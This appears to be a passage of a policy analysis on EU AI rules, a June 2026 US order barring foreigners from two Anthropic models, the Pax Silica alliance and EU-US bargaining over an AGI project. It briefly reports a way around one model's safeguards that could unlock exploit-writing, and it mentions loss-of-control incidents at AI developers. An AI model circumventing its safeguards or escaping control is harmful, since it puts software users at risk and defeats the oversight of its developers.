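Civil rights groups regard the omnibus as a retreat. In April 2026 more than 40 organisations wrote to the Parliament that the AI bill weakened protection against biometric identification and against AI in schools and medicine, according to The Next Web (2026). *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the package "a deregulation agenda sold as simplification" and criticises its weak evidence and rushed process. On 19 November, exactly a year after the proposal, a coalition appealed to legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

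The Commission replies that it is making the rules workable. Renate Nikolay, a senior official in its digital department, told members of the Parliament that the Commission's main goals were simpler rules and more competitive European companies, according to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"*. The official who cited Draghi said the Commission wanted everyone to be ready when the AI Act applied in full. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies find the simplification too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far.

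*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the Parliament, separates administrative simplification from changes of substance, which helps to test both claims. A shorter registration form or a single supervisor need not reduce anyone's protection. But someone wrongly rejected for a job by software in 2027 will lack safeguards that the original Act would have provided, and the exception for older systems can prolong the gap. The critics are right about this part of the law, but their charge is much weaker for general-purpose models, where the duties stayed the same and the Commission gained, on schedule, the power to impose fines.

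The Commission's defence depends on the standards being ready by December 2027. The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk rules once it had confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, and by the new dates at the latest. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so if the standards are late again, a further delay will need another law.

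## How Europe responded to the US access ban and the Pax Silica alliance

No European government has yet had to decide whether to join an AGI project. The closest comparable decision came in June 2026, when the EU and several member states joined Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains. They signed less than two weeks after the US government barred all foreigners from two of the strongest American models. In November the US presented a second, more ambitious text, and the Europeans were slower to agree.

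### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It applied to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 runs on Mythos but has safeguards to stop ordinary customers from using those abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered every foreign national, including those in the US and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

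The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally publishes lists of controlled technologies for exporters to check. An is-informed letter lets it tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first publishing a rule.

The order relied on this chain of reasoning:

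1. An AI model is itself a technology that export law can control.
2. Letting someone use a model over the internet releases that technology, even if the weights never leave the developer's servers.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner is an export, wherever that person is. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco needs a licence as much as a ministry in Ottawa does.

The third step is long-established American law, but the first two are new. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, controlled model weights and not the models themselves. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access. The department probably lacks that power now, since the bill would otherwise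 hardly be necessary.

Lutnick cited as legal grounds a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

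Anthropic could not check users' nationality on shared cloud infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). So it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its weaker models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

At least on paper, hosting the models in Europe would not have avoided the ban, because the order also required a licence for transfers within a foreign country. If a Dutch data centre had held a copy of Fable 5, the US government would still have claimed the right to decide who in the Netherlands could use it.

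### The American security case

Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A user who got past them might be able to use Mythos's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, reportedly raised the concern. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one instance, and that other public models could produce similar results, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls.

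Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services. Anthropic had itself argued that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, and one security researcher said of the company's warnings that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

But the order was poorly matched to the risk. It did not restrict American criminals, who could use a way around the safeguards as easily as foreign ones could. It also locked out the British government and some of the engineers best placed to fix the problem.

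Some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Hostility is probably not the whole explanation, because government concerns also forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages that month, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

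### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic announced that it could supply Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the administration lifted the controls on both models. Axios reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

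European governments had tried to get access back sooner. The EU held talks with the White House, and Britain asked for an exemption but was told there was "zero chance". Neither effort had a visible result. The first exemptions appear to have gone to American organisations and Anthropic's staff. A mid-June meeting between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Trump at the G7 summit in France may have mattered more than anything the allies did. Trump later said he no longer considered the company a national security threat.

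The EU was negotiating partly for access that it did not yet have. Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA had probably not started using it, because on 1 July the Commission was still hoping to obtain Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. The Next Web nevertheless lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that the order cut off. In the meantime the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

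### What Europeans made of the ban

The Commission objected that Washington had treated allies like everyone else, though it did not dispute that such powerful models might need controls. On 14 June it said that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the risks a "shared challenge". A few days later he challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe", according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

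In France, political leaders urged the government to speed up its support for Mistral. President Macron, who had put AI at the centre of France's G7 presidency, hosted a working lunch on the subject on 17 June, with Trump and Amodei both due to attend. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, said the episode showed that technological sovereignty "was never abstract". He still wanted Europe to cooperate with the US, but "from a position of strength".

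The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European experts called the US access ban a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next. European AI companies have fallen behind, and the continent lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them. Bertuzzi adds that governments remain divided over how much to spend on replacing American technology. The ban strengthened the case for independence but did not reduce its cost, so governments that disliked relying on Washington still had reason to stay on good terms with it.

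The ban also contradicted American policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration said it wanted allies to build on American technology. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes Washington's use of export controls as "somewhat erratic". A European hospital choosing between an American model and a weaker European one now has to consider that it could lose access to the American one over a weekend.

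### How the EU came to join Pax Silica

The US launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI less dependent on China, though the founding text does not name China. The early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Australia and India also joined before the EU did.

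The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* lists Greece, Finland and Sweden as member states that signed individually before the EU did. But Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts Greece among those joining in June, with the EU, Germany and the Netherlands.

The Commission wanted governments to join as a bloc and needed the Council's permission to sign for them. The Commission needs this permission even for a text with no legal force. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it.

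On 27 March 2026 the member states' representatives failed to give the Commission permission to negotiate. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reports that there was broad support but that France would have voted against. France disputed this account three days later, saying that seven other states had also asked for clarification and objected to the American refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). France's version is plausible, because France alone could not normally have blocked the Council. Either other states had doubts too, or they preferred not to outvote France on a matter of foreign relations.

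Besides objecting on procedure, France described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe and said it was incompatible with the EU's aim of technological sovereignty. Euronews reported at the start of June that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour and argued that the EU should present a united front to Washington.

Over the spring, the Commission asked the US how the alliance would work, whether it would overlap with the G7 and how it related to the existing EU-US partnership. After consulting the State Department, it confirmed that the declaration was a political statement without legal force and would not interfere with the EU's internal decisions.

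Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission would also ask Washington, in return, to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without any export restrictions. The Commission considered this access already guaranteed by the joint statement of August 2025, but that was a generous reading of another text that is not legally binding.

On 3 June the ambassadors approved EU participation in Pax Silica without discussion, and the Council was due to adopt the decision formally on 8 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). On 12 June the US cut off access to the models. The EU had sought an assurance about chips but apparently none about access to AI itself.

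### What a signatory commits to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* has fewer than 500 words and often uses verbs such as "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". Its signatories want to cooperate on the whole chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models", and to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices, such as dumping, and to make investments more secure.

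The words "as appropriate" leave each government free to decide whether to act. The passage on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is also cautious. It concerns cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", so Germany would enforce German and EU rules and the US would enforce American ones. The declaration creates no votes, secretariat, budget or deadlines, and does not mention AGI, the AI Act or data protection.

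Signatories do not have to contribute money either. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with awards of up to $50 million each.

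In the sentence most relevant to the ban, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which on any normal reading includes frontier models. Yet Britain, Japan and the other existing signatories lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else. The US did not break the agreement, because a promise to "endeavor" does not prohibit an export control, but membership gave the signatories no advantage in June.

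### Signing while the ban was in force

A senior European Commission official travelled to the US on Tuesday 23 June to sign the Pax Silica declaration, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU, including France. Germany and the Netherlands also joined individually that week. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were also due to join, which would bring the membership to 24, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

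The Dutch government cited chips and jobs as its reasons for joining Pax Silica. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the alliance would strengthen the country's trading position, and the government expects it to bring more financing for AI, according to its *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* reports that the Dutch signed despite disagreements with Washington over trade with China. Those disagreements matter to the Netherlands because American export policy affects where ASML can sell its machines.

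The governments went ahead despite the ban. They had settled the matter before it began, and reopening the mandate would have meant another argument with France. Refusing to sign would also have been a weak protest, since Washington had not offered access to the models in return for joining. Many of the benefits they hoped for concerned chips and minerals, which the order of 12 June did not affect.

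A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments will join Pax Silica and work with American technology where they can, and "build around what we can't". The Commission took roughly this approach. In the week after signing, it had a delegation in the US to plan a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, while Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

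### The San Francisco Declaration

Less than five months later, Washington tried to strengthen the alliance. On 15 November 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, hosted a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco. Ten countries, none of them EU member states, endorsed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity there: the US, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

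The San Francisco Declaration treats economic security as fundamental to national security and sets out a common framework for deciding which technologies and infrastructure need protection. The State Department said it gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

| | *Pax Silica Declaration* | San Francisco Declaration |
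| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | December 2025 | 15 November 2026 |
| Sensitive technologies | Mentioned but not defined | Goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capacity that AI supply chains need |
| Critical infrastructure | Mentioned but not defined | Ports, transport, communications, energy networks, digital platforms and similar systems |
| New bodies | None | Five proposed working groups |
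| Signatories from the EU | The EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Sweden and Finland | None at the ceremony |

The working groups would cover pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial and logistics hubs, and technology security. The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules against "undue access, influence or control".

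Pax Silica is still weak. Its signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or any binding restrictions on exports to China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 观察者网 relays the Financial Times.

### What worried the Europeans

EU governments objected before the ceremony to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

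The Europeans complained about the definitions, although they had signed a text in June that used the same two terms without defining them. An undefined term in a general statement does little harm, but the new definitions are broad, and governments are supposed to act on them together. The definitions could cover ASML's machines, German industrial components and the port of Rotterdam. Helberg told the Financial Times that the participants had agreed to treat the security of these things as a shared responsibility. If the Dutch accept that, they will still have no duty to consult Washington before licensing a sale by ASML, but they will find it harder to argue that the sale is none of Washington's business.

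The dispute over terminology probably comes from Trump's September order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". EU law has no such category, and a European minister who signed the declaration could seem to endorse a race to build something far more powerful than the AI systems it covers. The problem is legally minor, and a footnote could solve it.

Regulatory autonomy is the more serious concern. The Trump administration generally uses "pro-innovation" to mean light regulation, so a working group on pro-innovation policy could become a regular forum for pressing for changes to the AI Act. The vague word "undue" could also cause trouble. If the AI Office demanded the technical records of an American model, Washington could call the demand undue access to a sensitive technology, though nobody appears to have made that argument. The declaration would not oblige the Commission to withdraw the demand,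 but the Commission would have to answer an objection based on a text it had signed.

### Did the Europeans sign later?

The Financial Times reported on 16 November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission expected to sign that week. They do not appear to have done so by early December. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted the US and nine others as signatories, and Bureaucracy Times listed the same ten on 3 December. Neither article is strong evidence, because the Chinese one was attacking the original ceremony and the American one is datelined 17 November. A quiet later signature remains possible, perhaps with a European statement on how to interpret the text.

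The missing signatures are also weaker evidence of European resistance than they seem. The ten countries in San Francisco were the US and the early members of Pax Silica, so the "Founders Retreat" may have been mainly for founding members. Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and the other countries that were due to join in June are missing too, and nobody has attributed their absence to concern about the AI Act.

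Some of the delay could also be procedural. The Council authorised the Commission to join Pax Silica on the understanding that this would not affect EU rules and decisions. A declaration with common definitions and a working group on regulation goes further, so the Commission probably needed a new mandate. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands could have signed a non-binding text on their own, but they had argued for European unity or had reason to wait for it.

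Still, Euronews reported the objections three days before the ceremony, when the governments could have been preparing to sign. Most likely, real concerns delayed an already slow procedure.

### Why an AGI project would be a harder test

The Europeans could join Pax Silica despite the ban because membership required so little of them. Signing a 500-word statement of good intentions is almost no evidence that a government would accept the payments, training limits and trade embargoes of MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI".

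The EU's legal objections also went untested. The Commission joined on the understanding that the declaration would not affect EU rules, and the alliance has not asked members to supply health records, host a classified model or exempt an American developer from the AI Act. The San Francisco text barely addresses regulatory policy, yet it caused more difficulty than its weak wording would suggest. That fits the legal analysis, though one unfinished episode is limited evidence.

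The timetable is a better guide, at least to the minimum delay. The Commission signed 90 days after the failed attempt to give it a mandate, even though nobody was negotiating the text and no parliament had to ratify it. A binding agreement would need both negotiation and ratification, and would give France, which could only delay Pax Silica, more opportunities to obstruct it.

The ban, which Washington imposed in June with only a letter to one company, shows how exposed a customer is when another government controls the technology. A member that helps govern the project could be better protected. If the weights were split as in MacAskill's plan and half of the computing were outside the US, Washington would need the support of three other founders to withhold a model.

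That protection would depend on who ran the European data centres. If the operator were American, Lutnick could send it the same letter. The Dutch or German government would need an operator that was not subject to American orders and whose staff could run the model without help from the company that built it. Pax Silica offers its members neither, and the US has given no sign that it would agree to either in a larger project.

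## Whether regulatory difference is a bargaining chip or a dealbreaker

Joining Pax Silica required no change to EU law, so European governments have not yet had to choose between their digital rules and a place in an American project. If Washington forced that choice, the EU might trade some of the rules away, or the talks might fail because of them.

### Testing the two terms

A rule is a bargaining chip if the EU would relax it in exchange for something else, such as guaranteed access to computing power or the end of a tariff threat. It is a dealbreaker if it prevents an agreement no matter what is offered. The EU used network usage fees as a bargaining chip in the 2025 trade deal, when it promised not to adopt them. The delay to the high-risk rules was not clearly a bargaining chip, because the EU had its own reasons for it and got nothing identifiable in return. No rule has yet been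 a dealbreaker for an AGI project, because nobody has begun talks on one.

A rule can also be neither a bargaining chip nor a dealbreaker. If American developers can comply with it cheaply, Washington has little reason to offer concessions to change it or to walk away over it.

A deal has to satisfy two conditions:

- Europe joins if V − c > A
- The US admits Europe if K − d > S

V is the value of membership to Europe, c is what Europe loses by relaxing its rules, and A is the value of its best alternative, which is probably to buy American models while supporting its own developers. K is the value to the US of a project with Europe's contribution, d is what the US loses by accepting Europe's conditions, and S is the value to the US of a project without Europe. Relaxing a rule raises c and lowers d.

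The numbers in the table are invented to show how the model works. In each case, A and S are both 80. If Europe kept all its rules, its conditions would reduce the deal's value to the US by 30, to only 70, and the US would refuse.

| Invented numbers | Europe relaxes reporting deadlines | Europe opens up health records | Europe relaxes deadlines but fears a cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of membership to Europe (V) | 100 | 100 | 68 |
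| Cost of relaxed rules (c) | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| **Europe's result (alternative: 80)** | **95** | **65** | **63** |
| Value to the US with Europe (K) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of Europe's remaining conditions (d) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **American result (alternative: 80)** | **85** | **85** | **85** |
| Outcome | Agreement | No agreement | No agreement |

Relaxing the reporting deadlines costs Europe 5 and saves the US 15, so both sides gain and the deadlines are a chip.

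Opening up health records saves the US just as much, but Europe loses 35 from public anger and the risk that the Court of Justice strikes the deal down. This leaves Europe 15 worse off than under its alternative. The US could offer at most 5 to make up the difference before it preferred to go alone, so data protection is a dealbreaker.

In the last column, Europe relaxes only the deadlines but sees a 40 percent chance that the US will later cut it off, which would leave membership worth 20. The expected value of membership is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. Europe would refuse membership at that value even if it could keep every rule. It would agree to relax the deadlines and join only if it put the chance of a cut-off below about 19 percent.

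Threats work by making the other side's alternative worse. If a Dutch export ban lowered S from 80 to 65, the US would admit Europe with all its rules intact, because 70 would be better than going alone. If American chip restrictions lowered A to 60, Europe would accept even the deal on health records.

The model treats Europe as a single bargainer, but gains for the Netherlands do not compensate France, and a deal that suits most governments can still fail in the European Parliament.

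### What Europe could offer or withhold

Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" gives Washington several reasons to include allies, who would share the cost, provide talent and help secure the supply of chips. The best American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project than a national one. Money is the EU's weakest contribution, since Germany and the Netherlands would together cover only about 4 percent of the cost.

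MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make if Washington preferred to proceed without them. The chip-supplying countries could withhold lithography machines and other equipment, or sell them to China instead. This is Europe's strongest source of leverage, but ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources developed in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off parts. A ban would also take time to work, since machines already installed would keep running for as long as their owners could maintain them. The Netherlands could impose one alone only on narrow grounds such as public security.

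Allies could also close their markets to American AI. A 2023 EU law against economic coercion lets the Union restrict trade with a country that tries to force it to change its policies. Three analysts at a Bulgarian think tank argue in EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights* that the single market and its rules are Europe's main levers over models built elsewhere. That is convincing for companies that need European customers, but less so for a government project that puts security first. A ban would also deprive European hospitals and firms of American AI.

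The AI Office can apply pressure more precisely, by demanding records or restricting one model. EUalive reports more than twenty documented loss-of-control incidents in the industry this year, so the office has many incidents to ask about. However, the Commission could not safely offer to drop an investigation in return for a seat in the project. EU courts can annul a decision that an institution took for an improper purpose, and openly making such a deal would support the American complaint that Europe regulates for commercial advantage.

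Another of MacAskill's threats is to ban citizens from working on American AI projects. EU law protects the freedom to choose an occupation, and researchers already in California could stay there. Talk of a ban might also make highly trained Dutch specialists go sooner. They are increasingly tempted to leave for better opportunities, according to Dutch News' *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive* (2025).

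Europe could also threaten to build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI", but EUalive reports that it produced only two notable AI models in 2025, compared with 50 from the US and 30 from China. MacAskill himself thinks a rival programme is realistic mainly if AGI is further away. Allies could instead buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project, but most of those chips would be American designs, whose export Washington can block.

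His list also includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. These threats aren't credible from EU states, most of which rely on the US for their defence.

MacAskill accepts that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all power to whoever builds it. He also says the threats may not need to be very credible, because his plan requires little from the US. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which would make the threats less plausible. A threat to withhold machines does the most damage years before AGI, while American factories are still expanding, but governments would be most willing to make it when AGI is close and the threat matters less.

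### What the United States could offer or withhold

The United States can apply pressure faster than the EU. Washington imposed the June ban on foreign access with one letter, whereas the AI Office got its enforcement powers in August and was still assessing the companies' replies in late November. Washington can also offer access as a reward. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that leaders considered an arrangement for "trusted partners" that would help them build better defences against cyberattacks.

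Computing power gives the US a second source of leverage over Europe. EUalive, which favours strict enforcement, concedes that Europe cannot close the gap in frontier models before its planned large computing centres are running. Until then, European developers will depend heavily on American chips.

Threatening to withdraw security guarantees would be the strongest form of American pressure and the most dangerous. In September 2024, JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, suggested that American support for NATO should depend on Europe's respect for free speech, after an interviewer raised EU threats against Musk's platform X. The administration does not appear to have made a similar threat over the AI Act. If it did, Poland and Estonia might be much more willing to exempt American models than Ireland, which is outside NATO.

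All these forms of pressure become less effective with use. After the June ban, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country needed to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Every government that does so will have a better alternative the next time Washington makes a threat.

### Which rules the EU could trade

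| Kind of change | Who decides | How easily the EU could trade it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance and dates | The Commission for guidance; Parliament and the Council for dates in a law | Easily for guidance, fairly easily for dates |
| Enforcement discretion | The Commission for general-purpose models; independent authorities for data protection | Fairly easily for models, hardly at all for data |
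| Equivalence or mutual recognition | The Commission or the Council, sometimes with Parliament | Possible if the US has comparable rules |
| Amendment of duties | Parliament and the Council | With difficulty |
| Charter rights and the EU treaties | The Court of Justice interprets them; all 27 states must agree to change them | Almost impossible |

The Commission can revise its guidelines without a vote in Parliament. A written assurance for companies that supply only European armies, for example, would be a small concession for Europe. But it would not bind the Court, so the US would be relying on a prediction of how the Commission would behave. Changing the dates in a law gives more certainty but takes longer, and the AI omnibus took eight months.

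The Commission also has some choice over which cases it pursues and how large a fine it imposes. It could agree to inspect records at an American site, or give a new project time to comply. The next Commission could reverse such an arrangement, so Washington would probably offer less in return for it than for a change in the law. The Commission has much less room to bargain over data protection, because Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires independent authorities to supervise it, and the Commission cannot promise what the Dutch or Irish authority will do.

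Under an equivalence agreement, the EU would keep its rules but accept compliance with American ones as good enough. Medicines offer a precedent: the EU and US agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's factory inspections, though they did not do so across the whole EU until 2019. A newer example is Illinois's frontier AI law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead if the state's emergency agency has found that standard substantially equivalent.

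The AI Act has no equivalence clause for general-purpose models, so full equivalence would need an amendment. The AI Office could probably achieve some of the same effect without one by accepting an American audit as evidence that a provider meets part of the Code of Practice.

The unfinished argument over the GDPR shows how hard it can be to amend the duties themselves, even without an American demand.

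Charter rights are at the bottom of the ranking, but the Charter allows limits on most of them if the limits are set by law, are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. An AGI treaty could therefore permit some use of health records, but it could not take away patients' access to a court or let an agency reuse the records without limits. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* similarly distinguishes the EU's commitment to fundamental rights, which has stayed fixed, from the way the EU applies them, which it simplified considerably in 2025 and early 2026.

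### How far EU and American frontier rules differ

The US has no federal law that imposes duties comparable to the AI Act's on general-purpose models, but three large states have passed their own laws. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. At the federal level, the companies have signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

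| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Act binding, Code voluntary | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | None |
| Main scope | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Six signatory companies |
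| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Robust internal controls" |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | From 2 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None reported |
| Outside checks | AI Office can examine models | Developer describes its use of outside experts | Developer describes its use of outside experts | Annual independent audit | Independent auditor |
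| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | No | No | No | None reported |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | None |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and the EU Code largely agree on procedures, such as risk assessment, mitigation and published safety plans, but differ on which risks they cover. The state laws focus on catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. The EU's list of systemic risks also includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

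The tenfold difference between the thresholds would not matter to an AGI project, because its model would almost certainly exceed both. It matters more for smaller models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 in July, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The largest gap is in penalties. For a company with Microsoft's revenue, the EU's maximum fine is about 2,800 times the highest in New York or Illinois. The EU can also take a model off the market.

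Verification is weaker in the US too. SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Illinois added audits, which New York had dropped from its own law after months of negotiation, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that a developer can remove material from the audit report to protect national security, and that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. An AGI project could classify most of such a report.

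The state laws might barely apply to a US-led AGI project. Latham & Watkins notes that all three exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. The US Constitution also limits how far states can regulate federal work. The AI Act has no general exemption for foreign governments. American and European rules are therefore fairly close for OpenAI as a private company, but much further apart for a laboratory that the US government runs.

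### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also said they would work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

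Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that the accord has no legal force, while the EU can fine the same companies. Rugaber and colleagues write that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

The accord endorses, at least in principle, outside checks on a developer's safety work, and it leaves open turning its steps into law. Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A federal audit law would give the EU something to recognise as equivalent. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license independent auditors.

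Federal action could also widen the gap. A White House order of December 2025 told the communications regulator to consider a reporting standard that would override state laws. Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive in court without clearer authority from Congress.

### Attempts to raise the common standard

Many European governments would rather strengthen American rules than weaken their own. On 22 September, a week before the accord, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory tests before frontier models are released. They also want qualified outside experts to assess the models and governments to share reports of serious incidents. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance.

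The signatories include the leaders of Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia. These are four of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan, just enough to block a decision to deploy a model. If they kept to their statement, they could insist on testing before each release, which would achieve some of what the AI Act does. However, the US, Britain, Japan and France did not sign, although France has pressed for safety cooperation in the G7.

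The Democrats' win in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 has encouraged the Commission to try again. It is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Echikson and Bologa argue that AI safety may be one of the areas where the two sides could move closest, but they stress that Trump keeps his veto and his powers over trade and foreign policy. Trump rejected a G7 working group on AI incidents in the autumn, so he is unlikely to sign a law modelled on the AI Act.

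### The case for a bargaining chip

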